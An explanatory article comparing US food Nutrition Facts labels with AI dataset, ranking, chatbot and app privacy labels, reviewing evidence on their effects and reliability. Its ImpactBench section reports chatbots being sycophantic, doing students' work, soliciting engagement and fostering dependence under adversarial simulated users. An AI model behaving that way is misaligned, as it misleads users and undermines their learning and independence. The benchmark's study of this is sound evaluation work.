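# Food nutrition labels as a model for AI dataset and model labels

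## What the Nutrition Facts label is and what it achieved for food

In artificial intelligence, a dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to build or test a model. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into predictions, text or other outputs. A model card is a short document, usually written by the developer, that states the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Since 2018, researchers, companies and governments have proposed short standard labels for datasets and models. Many have a format based on American food labels, and one of the earliest, the Dataset Nutrition Label, is also named after them.

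The Nutrition Facts label is the standard panel of nutrient amounts that US law requires on most packaged food. Its effects on what people eat seem modest. Its clearest success is probably in getting manufacturers to change what is in their products (reformulation), though other causes also contributed to those changes. Manufacturers write the figures themselves, and the government checks few of them.

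### From a voluntary label to a legal requirement

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food labels in the United States, proposed a standard nutrition label in 1973. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal to consumers who wanted better information as processed food spread. The label stayed voluntary for most products, and manufacturers had to print nutrition figures only if they added nutrients to a food or made a nutritional claim about it.

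Congress made nutrition information compulsory and required a standard format in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. Most food products had to carry the label by the mid-1990s, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Labeling*. A different agency, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), sets the rules for meat and poultry.

In 2003 the FDA ordered manufacturers to list trans fat on the label starting in 2006. Trans fat came mostly from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil, and it raises the risk of heart disease. In 2016 the agency redesigned the whole panel. The new version shows calories in larger type, lists added sugars, uses more realistic serving sizes, and replaces vitamins A and C with vitamin D and potassium. Large manufacturers had until January 2020 to switch, which is why some histories date the new panel to that year.

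In January 2025 the FDA also proposed a second, smaller label for the front of the package, to help shoppers interpret the amounts of sodium, saturated fat and added sugar. The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026, when Mayne (2026), a former FDA official, argued in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* that finishing it should be a top priority. The administration had shifted its attention to "ultra-processed" food, a disputed term for industrially made products with ingredients that few people use at home. *Kennedy signals new course for food labels* (Crawford, 2026) reported in June that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. expected a federal definition of the term to drive major changes to front-of-package labels. The draft definition that followed is for research purposes and does not itself require a label. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer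 group, has objected that the draft does not precisely capture the foods directly linked to health concerns (Food Safety News, *Consumer group questions government's proposed definition of ultra-processed foods*, 2026).

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Cory Booker also introduced a bill, the Food Labeling Modernization Act of 2026, in the summer. *Bill would require transparent nutrition information on food labels* (Beach, 2026) described it as the first overhaul of food labels in more than 30 years, although the label was redesigned in 2016. Neither the bill nor the FDA's proposal has yet changed what manufacturers must print.

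### How the panel works

Everything on the panel refers to one serving. Manufacturers must base the serving on a reference amount that the FDA publishes for each category of food, which reflects how much people customarily eat at one time. They convert that amount into a household measure such as a cup or a slice. Without this rule, a company could halve the calories on its label by halving the serving.

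The list of nutrients is fixed too. The label gives the serving size and the number of servings, then calories, then total, saturated and trans fat, cholesterol, sodium, carbohydrate, fibre, total and added sugars, protein, and four vitamins and minerals. The order and the units are the same on a box of cereal and a tin of soup, so a shopper can compare them line by line.

The figures come from the manufacturer. The FDA does not approve a label before the product goes on sale, and it does not prescribe how a company must arrive at its numbers, so many companies calculate them from databases of ingredients instead of sending the food to a laboratory. What the law does fix is the test that a number has to pass if the FDA analyses the product. GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, gives the tolerances:

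- Calories, and nutrients such as fat and sugar that people may want to limit, may exceed the declared amount by no more than 20 percent.
- Vitamins and other nutrients that occur naturally in the food must reach at least 80 percent of the declared amount.
- Nutrients that the manufacturer has added must reach the full declared amount.

The allowance for natural nutrients exists because soil and weather affect them, and because laboratories differ in their methods.

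A bare figure in milligrams means little to most people, so the panel also states a percentage of the Daily Value, the reference daily amount of a nutrient. For sodium the Daily Value is 2,300 mg. Suppose a serving of soup contains 460 mg. Then

$$\frac{460\ \text{mg}}{2300\ \text{mg}} = 0.20 = 20\%$$

and the label reads 20%. The FDA's rule of thumb is that 5 percent or less is low and 20 percent or more is high, so this soup is salty. If the tin holds two servings, whoever finishes it has eaten 40 percent of the day's reference amount. The tolerance matters here as well: the soup could contain up to 552 mg of sodium a serving, or 24 percent of the Daily Value, and the label would still be legal.

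The Daily Value is a policy choice as well as a scientific one. Before the redesign, the Daily Value for sodium was 2,400 mg, and the same soup's label would have shown 19 percent. Some lines have no percentage because the FDA set no Daily Value for them, so for trans fat, for instance, shoppers see only the grams.

### What changed in people's diets

Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) made the largest attempt to pool the evidence, in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*. They searched ten databases in 2014 for studies published after 1990 and kept 60 intervention studies, which measure what happens when someone introduces a label. Such studies avoid the bias in simply comparing people who read labels with people who don't, which would overstate the label's effect because readers tend to eat better anyway. The studies covered 111 interventions in 11 countries.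 The meta-analysis gave more weight to the more precise studies and allowed the true effect to differ between settings.

Labelling cut consumers' intake of calories by 6.6 percent, total fat by 10.6 percent and other unhealthy options by about 13 percent, and raised their vegetable consumption by 13.5 percent. The researchers found no significant effect on saturated fat, protein, fruit or whole grains.

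The meta-analysis behind these numbers pooled the Nutrition Facts panel with calorie counts on restaurant menus, symbols on the front of packages, claims such as "low-sodium" and other notices at the point of sale, so the numbers do not measure the effect of the panel alone. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference by label type or placement. That is some reason to extend the result to the panel, but not a strong one, because the analysis could have missed a real difference. Most of the studies also looked at specific meals or products, as Medical Xpress' *Front and center* (2018) noted. Someone who orders a lighter lunch because of a menu label may eat more at dinner, so the 6.6 percent fall may not carry over to the whole diet.

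Later research has focused on labels that help shoppers interpret the numbers. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song et al., 2021) reviewed 156 studies, 101 of them randomised trials. Traffic-light labels, which colour each nutrient red, amber or green, multiplied the odds of choosing a more healthful product by 1.5. Warnings that a product is high in a particular nutrient multiplied them by 3.6. The Nutrition Facts panel has neither colours nor warnings, and helps shoppers interpret its numbers only by giving the percentage of the Daily Value.

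*The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a 2025 modelling study for England, used that review to assume that traffic-light labels would reduce the energy in the packaged food people buy by 6.5 percent (plausible range 1.9 to 11.1 percent) and that nutrient warnings would reduce it by 12.9 percent. The study treated reformulation as a separate route by which labels affect health. The modellers found no evidence about how the effect of labels on shoppers changes over time, so they had to assume that shoppers respond at once and never return to their old habits. The estimates therefore depend on the short-run effects lasting, which the model cannot test.

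### What changed in the products

Manufacturers respond to labels too, and a shopper who never reads the panel still benefits when a recipe improves. Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling reduced artificial trans fat in products by 64.3 percent and sodium by 8.9 percent. They found no significant change in calories, saturated fat or fibre.

The evidence behind both figures is limited. The trans fat estimate comes from three studies and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 37.5 to 91.1 percent. The sodium estimate comes from four studies, and its interval is 0.6 to 17.3 percent, so the effect could be close to zero. Other research has not supplied the missing evidence for the American panel. A 2023 review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, found 39 articles on how companies respond to labels on the front of the package, but 21 of them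 dealt with Australia and New Zealand.

The label may not account for all of the trans fat decline, but the FDA's later action against partially hydrogenated oils cannot explain the pooled figure. In 2015 the FDA decided that these oils no longer counted as generally safe, and gave manufacturers three years to remove them or prove their safety. Shangguan and colleagues had already run their search for studies in 2014.

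Other explanations are harder to rule out. The labelling rule coincided with heavy publicity about trans fat and heart disease, and with lawsuits against food companies over trans fat. New York City began to restrict artificial trans fat in restaurants in 2007 and other places followed, which gave suppliers a reason to develop substitute oils that any manufacturer could then buy. A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of all these events in its estimate of the label's effect.

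Studies that take their data from labels will also overstate the decline in trans fat. *When Zero Means Some, Confusion Reigns* (Heinzerling, 2016) explains that the FDA told companies to report trans fat as 0 grams if a serving contained less than 0.5 grams, because it did not think laboratories could reliably detect smaller amounts. A biscuit with 0.4 grams a serving is therefore labeled as having 0 grams, but someone who eats five servings takes in 2 grams. The rule also gave manufacturers a target of getting below 0.5 grams a serving.

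The label seems to have been one of several causes of the decline in trans fat. It let shoppers compare previously undisclosed amounts across competing products, at a time when the public had learned that the best amount was zero and substitutes were becoming available. Few nutrients meet those conditions, which may be why calories and saturated fat did not change. Eliminating the remaining trans fat took the 2015 decision, which was in effect a ban.

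Labelling rules can also change recipes for the worse. The clearest case is sesame, which involves the allergen declaration near the ingredients list rather than the Nutrition Facts panel. Packaged food in the United States must identify every major allergen it contains. Congress added sesame to the list of major allergens in 2021, effective January 2023, so that people allergic to it could avoid it.

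Bakeries found this difficult because sesame seeds spread easily. A plant that makes both seeded and plain buns has to clean its equipment very thoroughly, or run separate lines, to keep sesame out of the plain ones. Food safety rules require companies to control such contamination, and a "may contain sesame" notice does not excuse them from doing so. But the law did not forbid sesame as an ingredient, so some companies added a little sesame flour to products that had never contained any, and declared it. Olive Garden did this with its breadsticks. The labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had fewer safe foods than before the law, which Congress had intended to help them. The FDA disliked the practice but accepted that it was legal. In 2024 it warned a large bakery company, Bimbo, against declaring sesame on bread made without it.

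In both cases manufacturers looked for the cheapest way to satisfy the rule. They replaced trans fat with better oils, but added sesame to foods because that was cheaper than keeping it out.

### Who checks the figures

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, has made the best-known case that the food label is less reliable than it looks. *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law* (Heinzerling, 2014) describes rules for almost every statement a seller can make about food, and agencies that lack the money to enforce them. In a 2015 article, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), Heinzerling adds that the USDA seems to have given up random sampling and handed much of the oversight of labels to the companies.

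Shen and colleagues repeat two figures from this critique in the debate about AI. Citing Heinzerling, they write that the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, and that 48 percent of products in random samples from 1994 misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Both figures appear in GAO's audit, with some context that makes them less damning.

Courts issued only two injunctions in the ten fiscal years to 2007, one of them against Natural Ovens Bakery after what FDA documents describe as 20 years of noncompliance. Over the same period, the FDA also obtained 21 court-ordered seizures of food with labelling violations, and from 2002 it refused entry to about 2,500 imported product lines a year for the same reason. Those refusals are a real sanction, but they fall on importers. A domestic manufacturer with a wrong number on its panel faced little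 risk of court action.

Most of the figures on the panel were about right in the label's early years, even with little enforcement. In 1994 the FDA bought 300 randomly selected products, tested them, and found that 87 percent of the nutrient values were within the legal range. Vitamins A and C did worst, with 48 percent of samples outside the range for each. When the agency repeated the test in 1996, 91 percent of all values were within range, and failures for vitamin C had dropped to 12 percent. The failure rate for vitamin A barely changed, at 47 percent, which the FDA blamed partly on the lack of a standard method for measuring it.

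It is unclear whether the labels stayed accurate, because the FDA had done no random sampling since the 1990s and had no plans to resume, as GAO found in 2008. The agency still tested products that looked suspicious, 1,651 of them between 2000 and 2006, and found violations in 24 percent. That rate can't be applied to food in general, since inspectors had often picked the samples for an obvious fault, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar. Alarmingly, 4 of 10 infant formulas tested lacked nutrients that the law requires.

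Inspections had not kept up with the industry either. The number of domestic food firms under the FDA grew from about 51,000 in 2001 to more than 65,000 in 2007, while the number that the FDA and the states inspected fell from 14,721 to 14,566. The FDA told inspectors in its guidance to look at three labels on each visit, but it had no reliable record of how many they had looked at. Its labelling office had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff working on food labels. These figures describe the FDA as it was in 2007, not as it is today.

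Federal food law does not allow the private lawsuits that might have made up for some of this. It reserves enforcement to the government, so a shopper who finds a false number on a panel cannot sue under it. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a separate statute on unfair competition. In 2014, in a case brought by the pomegranate juice maker POM Wonderful against Coca-Cola, the Supreme Court held that the food law does not prevent such suits. Heinzerling wants Congress to give ordinary citizens a right to sue as well.

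For now, consumers often sue under state consumer protection laws. In *A Series of Reflections on "Food Fight"* (Roberts, Kessler and colleagues, 2015), the law professor Sam Wiseman notes that many of these suits have succeeded and that some companies changed their advertising before the case was over. Most of the disputes he describes concern words such as "natural", which the FDA had not defined, rather than the numbers on the panel. When federal rules specify how a number is reported, they can protect the manufacturer. A California shopper sued Nestlé over Coffee-mate, a coffee creamer that was labeled "0g Trans Fat" on the front of the package but contained some trans fat. The court dismissed the case because the FDA's rounding rule allowed the zero.

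## Labels that researchers write for datasets, rankings and chatbots

Food manufacturers fill in a format that the government designed. No government had set a format for datasets in 2018, so a group of researchers designed one through a fellowship programme at MIT and Harvard.

### The Dataset Nutrition Label

Developers tend to look for bias in a model after training it, and often after deploying it. If they trace the bias to the data, they have to start again, and by then the model may have harmed someone. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a short label that would let developers check a dataset before building anything on it.

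Holland and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey to see how common it was to check data before building a model. Of the respondents, 47 percent said they did some analysis of their data first, and 74 percent said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. Most (59 percent) relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the survey had a small reach and drew mostly on Americans and Europeans in the private sector. Its figures are therefore more useful as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of how common it is.

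The prototype copies the typeface and black-on-white layout of the Nutrition Facts label, and Holland and colleagues call a dataset's contents its "ingredients". They also cite surveys about the food label as evidence that labels work. In these surveys, more than 80 percent of shoppers said they looked at the label when choosing food, and about a third said they had stopped buying a product because of it. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the intervention studies that Shangguan and colleagues later pooled. Holland and colleagues say little about reformulation. They hoped that labels would push publishers to collect better data, which would be the equivalent for datasets, but they noted that research on the food label had mostly looked at consumers rather than industry.

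The prototype has seven parts, or modules:

| Module | What it shows | How it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | Mostly by hand |
| Provenance | Source, contact details, version history | By hand |
| Variables | A description of each column | By hand |
| Statistics | Simple statistics for each column | Automatically |
| Pair plots | How two columns, chosen by the reader, vary together | Automatically |
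| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | By software, with some manual work |
| Ground truth correlations | How a column correlates with an outside source such as the census | By software, with some manual work |

Only the metadata module is compulsory, because Holland and colleagues wanted a label that would suit many kinds of data and that owners of private datasets could also use. As a result, two datasets could both have complete labels whose only common entries are facts about the file, whereas every food label has the same lines in the same order. The modules most likely to expose a bias are also optional. Holland and colleagues rate the last three modules in the table as revealing the most about the underlying data, which gives a company with a private dataset a defensible reason to omit them.

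### A worked example

Holland and colleagues tried the label on "Dollars for Docs", a database compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. It lists payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015.

The first three modules describe the file, its origin and its columns. The statistics module, run on a sample of 500 rows, shows that the blood thinner Xarelto appears most often among the products and the heartburn drug Aciphex least often. The pair plots can show payment size by the recipient's state, and California and New York stand out. Both states are populous, so a careful analyst would next adjust for population. The probabilistic model estimates how likely a drug with few entries is to attract payments in each state.

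The last module compares the payments with the 2010 census. For each zip code it takes a total from the dataset, $x_i$, and a demographic figure from the census, $y_i$, such as the share of residents who are white. It then computes the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Payments turned out to have a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. Spending per person showed similar overall trends.

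A model that predicts payments from location might partly be tracking race, even though the dataset has no column for race. But the correlation doesn't establish a cause. For instance, teaching hospitals are mostly in cities, which alone could produce the rural figure. Holland and colleagues describe such results as flags for an analyst to follow up.

The prototype has no equivalent of the Daily Value, which lets a shopper judge whether a number is high or low. The census comparison comes closest, because it compares the data with an outside reference. But the label's author chooses that reference, and no one has set a threshold for when a correlation is too strong. The share of missing cells has no set threshold either, since a gap that hardly matters in one project could ruin another. The FDA can set one Daily Value for sodium because most adults need roughly similar diets, but datasets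 have no standard use on which to base a reference amount.

The prototype also handled only tables, and Holland and colleagues limited their work to datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows, which excludes the huge collections of text and images used to train today's chatbots. They designed the label for data specialists, not the public. They said user testing should guide later designs, but did not report testing whether people with the label chose better datasets than people without it.

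Such a test is feasible. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, gave 235 people either a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system or a full report, and asked them to write an email for or against the system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is evidence for short formats in general, though writing an email is quite different from choosing a dataset.

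### How the label changed

Data scientists and dataset owners who commented on the prototype told its designers that a single fixed label could not suit everyone. They usually had a purpose in mind for a dataset and wanted to know about problems that affected that purpose. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the designers, by then called the Data Nutrition Project, rebuilt the label around these purposes in 2020.

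In the second version of the label, a reader picks a use for the data and then the kind of prediction they want to make. For a set of skin images, one option is diagnosing a lesion from a picture. The label then shows alerts about problems relevant to the reader's choices. It also has an overview page with badges that show basic facts, such as whether the dataset contains information about people and whether it has had an ethical review.

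The alerts use traffic-light colours, but with different meanings from those on food labels. The Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label* uses red for problems with no known remedy, such as missing data, yellow for problems that have one, such as following the terms of a licence, and green for information that needs no action. A serious problem is therefore yellow if it has a known fix, and a trivial one is red if it has none, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the colours for a scale of severity.

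The second version also dropped most of the statistics. Written answers replaced the automatic modules because the feedback stressed context, though Chmielinski and colleagues expected to bring numbers back later. The label's maker has to identify the alerts, so the result depends on what that person knows and is willing to write down. Chmielinski and colleagues worried that a future version might let someone "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults.

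A third version followed in 2022. The person writing a label answers about 60 questions. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) counts 55 and notes that most of the answers are free text. The best-documented example is a label for SLICE-3D, a set of more than 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centres. More than 13,000 people entered a 2024 contest to build cancer-detecting models from it. Li, Taylor and colleagues filled in the answers from published descriptions and correspondence with the dataset's curators, as they describe in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (2025). Two dermatologists reviewed the draft, and the Data Nutrition Project approved the final version.

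The finished label gives developers useful warnings that the dataset has no record of patients' skin tone, few malignant lesions compared with benign ones, and no cases of some rare cancers. Li and colleagues therefore advise against using the dataset to build models for people with darker skin. The colours have changed again, to green for "safe", yellow for "risky" and grey for "unknown". This makes the label more like the Daily Value, because the colours help readers interpret each fact. However, the ratings are a few experts' judgement of one dataset, and Li and colleagues concede that different authors may produce different labels.

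The SLICE-3D label received more review than most food labels do before a product goes on sale. But the Data Nutrition Project, which approved the label, also helped write it, and two of its members co-wrote the paper. The nonprofit also sells labelling to owners of private datasets and offers them a "certified" label. In 2024 it said on its website that it was still refining how it validates labels.

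Adoption seems to have been small. The project has labelled other skin-image datasets, New York housing data and LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned images that developers have used to train image models. It has also worked with the United Nations on quality measures for humanitarian data. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* page listed plans for a library of labels for influential datasets and for research with data scientists on how useful the label is. In November 2025, seven years after the prototype, Li and colleagues wrote that the label's direct effect on which datasets people choose, and on how well their models perform, "remains underexplored". The need for manual work and expert review probably limits the label's spread, and Li and colleagues hope to automate more of the work.

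### Ranking Facts

*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presents Ranking Facts, a web tool that takes a table and a scoring formula and automatically computes a label for the resulting ranking. The paper's main example is a ranking of university computer science departments.

The "Recipe" panel lists the measures in the formula and their weights. The "Ingredients" panel lists the measures that are associated with a high rank, which may be different. Applicants' average score on the GRE, an admissions test, was part of the formula for ranking departments, but it had little effect on the result because the top ten departments had about the same scores as the rest. A reader who saw only the formula would have thought that test scores affected the ranking.

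Another panel shows whether the order is stable. Suppose that a formula gives equal weight to publications and staff numbers, each scored out of 10. Department A has 10 for publications and 8 for staff, and department B has 8 and 9.6:

$$A = 0.5(10) + 0.5(8) = 9.0 \qquad B = 0.5(8) + 0.5(9.6) = 8.8$$

A is ahead. If the weight on publications falls to 0.4 and the weight on staff rises to 0.6, A scores 8.8 and B scores 8.96, so B is ahead even though neither department has changed.

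Ranking Facts detects this danger by fitting a straight line to the scores in order of rank and measuring how steeply the line falls. If each department in the top ten scored 0.2 points less than the one above, the slope would be 0.2. In their example, Yang and colleagues treat a ranking as unstable if its slope is 0.25 or lower, so this one would count as unstable. The cut-off makes sense only for a given scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the slope to 2 without making the order any more stable.

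This kind of instability affects published rankings. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) examined CSMetrics, a ranking of computer science departments that depends on one adjustable weight. Moving the weight from 0 to 1 produced 336 different orderings of the top 100 departments. The published ordering held over 0.3 percent of that range, about the share it would have if all 336 orderings divided the range equally.

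The remaining panels cover diversity and fairness. The diversity panel compares the top ten with the full list, and in the example it shows that only large departments reached the top ten. The fairness panel runs three statistical tests of whether a group, here large or small departments, does worse than its share of the list would suggest. An "unfair" result describes proportions and does not by itself show discrimination. The data included counts of publications and staff, both of which favour large departments for reasons that need not involve discrimination.

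Yang and colleagues argue that the company or institution that produces a ranking should be responsible for explaining it, because it knows the method and outsiders would have to reverse-engineer it. Two of them, Julia Stoyanovich and Bill Howe, extended the argument to data and models in a 2019 article, *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models*. They argued that the process that produces the data or model should also generate its label, automatically or nearly so. A label generated this way is easy to update when the data change and leaves less room for flattering descriptions.

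Whoever runs Ranking Facts supplies the data and chooses the characteristic to test for fairness, so a vendor could choose one on which its ranking does well. The 2018 version could handle only characteristics with two values. Software also can't work out from a table whether the people in it consented or who is missing from it, so someone has to answer questions about this, as with the later Dataset Nutrition Labels.

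### A label for chatbots

Researchers need access to a dataset to label it, and companies often keep theirs private. Chatbots are easier to label because anyone with access can test how they behave. In October 2026, a group led by the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California, UC Berkeley and the Psychology of Technology Institute released ImpactBench, a set of tests of how chatbots treat their users. It summarises each model's results on a one-page "AI Nutrition Label", with grades in ten categories, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), harmful bias and support for learning.

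The researchers score the models themselves rather than relying on the companies' assessments. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project, and the researchers tested a Google model. Nothing suggests that this support affected the scores.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of ten chatbots on 809 behaviours that the researchers defined, 460 beneficial and 349 harmful. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote three situations, each in one version for a teenager and one for an adult. A second model then played the user in a conversation with each chatbot, with a hidden aim of drawing out bad behaviour. A third model read the conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. In total, there were $809 \times 6 \times 10 = 48{,}540$ conversations.

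The project's own experts checked samples of the automated judge's work, agreeing with it in 80.5 percent of assessments and disagreeing in 6.9 percent. On a smaller set of 18 behaviours, the majority view of an outside panel matched the judge 83.3 percent of the time. The panel members often disagreed with each other about some behaviours. This suggests that the definitions were unclear or that experts differ about what good behaviour is, which an automated judge can't settle.

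The published pass rates, averaged over the ten models, include these:

| Area | Beneficial behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

The low scores for learning came mostly from chatbots doing students' work for them. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas but ended by supplying a complete essay. In *Reading the Label on AI*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) reports that the best and worst models were nearly 39 points apart on avoiding harm but only about 16 points apart on being helpful.

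These scores are reasonable evidence of how the tested models compare with a difficult user. The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the scores do not mean that chatbots behave harmfully in 47 percent of ordinary conversations. The MIT Media Lab warns against that reading. It adds that the tests do not directly measure effects on people, so a chatbot that passes a test for supporting independence may still leave its users more dependent. Companies also change their models and add instructions, memory and safeguards that the tests did not include.

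The overall averages are more reliable than the scores for single behaviours. Each behaviour is tested in 60 conversations, six per model, so one conversation changes a model's score for that behaviour by almost 17 percentage points. Chatbots avoided soliciting further engagement in only one of 60 conversations (1.7 percent), which is striking even in a sample that small. Comparisons between age groups are less reliable because each group has only 30 conversations per behaviour. On one measure, chatbots were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without cues that encourage dependence, a difference of six conversations. Among 809 behaviours, some gaps of that size would probably appear by chance.

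## Labels that companies write about their own software

The nutrition-label format first reached software as a privacy label, about nine years before the Dataset Nutrition Label. Companies usually explain what they do with personal data in a privacy policy, a long legal document that makes it hard to find a particular fact or compare two companies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a label to solve this problem. App stores later adopted the idea, but had developers write the labels for their own apps.

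### The privacy experiments

Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) borrowed ideas for their privacy label from nutrition, warning and energy labels and from a standard privacy notice for banks, and refined it with two focus groups. Each row of the label's grid is a kind of information, such as contact details or location, and each column is a use or a recipient, such as marketing or other companies. A symbol in each cell shows whether the company uses or shares the information that way and whether the customer can refuse.

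The researchers then asked 24 people in a laboratory to find particular facts in both the label and ordinary written policies. With the label, participants found information faster and more accurately, and enjoyed the task more.

A later, larger online study, *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010), compared five formats with 764 participants: the full grid, a shorter grid, a short text with standard wording, an ordinary full-length policy, and a "layered" policy that puts a summary before the full text. The first three formats, which were standardised, improved accuracy, speed and enjoyment. In *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* (2010), Malcolm Crompton, a former Australian privacy commissioner, described the result as a win for the food-label table. But one of the standardised formats was plain text, so some of the benefit probably came from giving every company's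 notice the same structure rather than from the table.

The laboratory submitted the study to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Advisory Board Member Lorrie Cranor Submits CUPS Reports to FTC*. The study is good evidence that people can find a fact in a label when asked to. It does not show whether they would look without being asked, or whether they would change which company they use. The researchers also wrote the labels themselves, so the experiments could not show how accurate a company's own label would be.

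### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to Google Play in 2022. In both stores, the developer fills in a form about what data the app collects and why, and the store turns the answers into a label.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, tested 1,687 iPhone apps from the German App Store. They put known data on a phone, opened each app without interacting with it, and recorded what it sent over the internet. At least 276 apps, or 16 percent, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because the test would have missed data that an app collects only after someone signs up or starts using it.

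Other audits compared labels with the same apps' privacy policies and found many more problems. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, checked 40 popular Android apps by hand in 2023 and judged nearly 80 percent of the labels false or misleading. Google objected that a privacy policy may cover everything a company does, while the label covers a single app. *ATLAS* (Jain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used software to compare labels and policies for iPhone apps across the App Store. Of the apps that had both, 88 percent had at least one possible discrepancy.

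The 16 percent figure is the most useful of the three because it is based on what the apps did. When a label and a policy disagree, either could be wrong, and the software used to analyze the policies also makes mistakes. None of the three figures is comparable with the FDA's accuracy rates for food labels, because the FDA counted individual values, whereas these audits counted apps with at least one fault. A label with many entries has many chances to contain a fault.

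Developers can write inaccurate labels without meaning to. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 iPhone developers work on labels for their own apps. Some misunderstood Apple's definitions. Apps also contain code from advertising and analytics companies, and a developer may not know everything this code collects.

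The Federal Communications Commission created the US Cyber Trust Mark in 2024 as a voluntary security label for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors. Independent, accredited laboratories were meant to test the devices. The company chosen to lead the programme, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 after the commission opened an investigation into UL's ties to China, and the programme had no lead administrator at the start of 2026.

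### Twilio's AI Nutrition Facts

Twilio sells messaging and customer-service software to other businesses. In August 2023 it introduced "AI Nutrition Facts" for its products and features that use AI. Twilio described the format as "mimicking the food nutrition labels you're likely already familiar with". The main readers are businesses deciding whether to let a feature handle their own and their customers' data.

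One current label covers Console Assistant, a chatbot in the control panel that Twilio's customers use. The assistant answers questions from Twilio's documentation, helps customers work out why messages failed to arrive, and can pass them on to human support. After a short description of the product, the label from Twilio has these lines:

| Line | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Ladder level | N/A | None given |
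| Feature is optional | Yes | None given |
| Model type | Generative | None given |
| Base model | Azure OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | None given |
| Base model trained with customer data | No | None given |
| Customer data shared with model vendor | No | The vendor receives the data for processing only, and does not train the base model on it |
| Training data anonymized | N/A | None given |
| Data deletion | Yes | Customers can delete conversations, and deletion is automatic after 30 days |
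| Human in the loop | Yes | Customers can review answers, give feedback and contact human support |
| Data retention | 30 days | None given |
| Logging and auditing | Yes | None given |
| Guardrails | Yes | Protections against misuse and malicious instructions; the assistant cannot change an account |
| Input/output consistency | Yes | Answers draw on Twilio's documentation |

The base model is the general-purpose model that Twilio built the assistant on, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4.1, supplied through Microsoft's cloud service. Because the label names the model, a buyer can look up independent tests of it, but those tests would not cover the instructions, documents and safeguards that Twilio has added.

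The Privacy Ladder is Twilio's own four-level scale for how a model uses customer data:

| Level | Whose data the model uses | Who can use the model | Personal information included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One customer's | That customer | No |
| 2 | One customer's | That customer | Yes |
| 3 | Several customers' | Several customers | No, unless anonymised first |
| 4 | Several customers' | Several customers | Yes |

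The ladder is the part of the label most like the percent Daily Value, because it combines several facts into a grade that readers can compare across products. Console Assistant has no level, probably because Twilio does not use customer data to train its model.

Some of the one-word answers are misleading without their notes. The answer for sharing data with the model vendor is "No", but the vendor does receive the data to process it. The "No" seems to mean only that the vendor may not train on the data, and a reader who skipped the note would conclude that the data stays with Twilio. The answer for "Human in the loop" is "Yes", but the human is the customer, who reads the AI's answer and can complain about it. Almost any chatbot would meet that standard, whereas the term often means that a person checks or approves what an AI system does before it takes effect.

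Most of the label is about data handling. It has no figure for how often the assistant gives a wrong answer or how often someone gets past its safeguards. The lines on guardrails and consistency concern the assistant's behaviour, but they describe how Twilio designed it and give no test results. Two products could both have a "Yes" on each line even if one made ten times as many mistakes. A business that worries mainly about where its customers' data goes can learn some of what it needs to know from the label, but the label is a poor guide to whether the assistant works.

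Twilio also launched a public tool that lets any company make a label in the same format. Twilio described no check on what companies enter, so labels in this format are self-declared, whoever publishes them.

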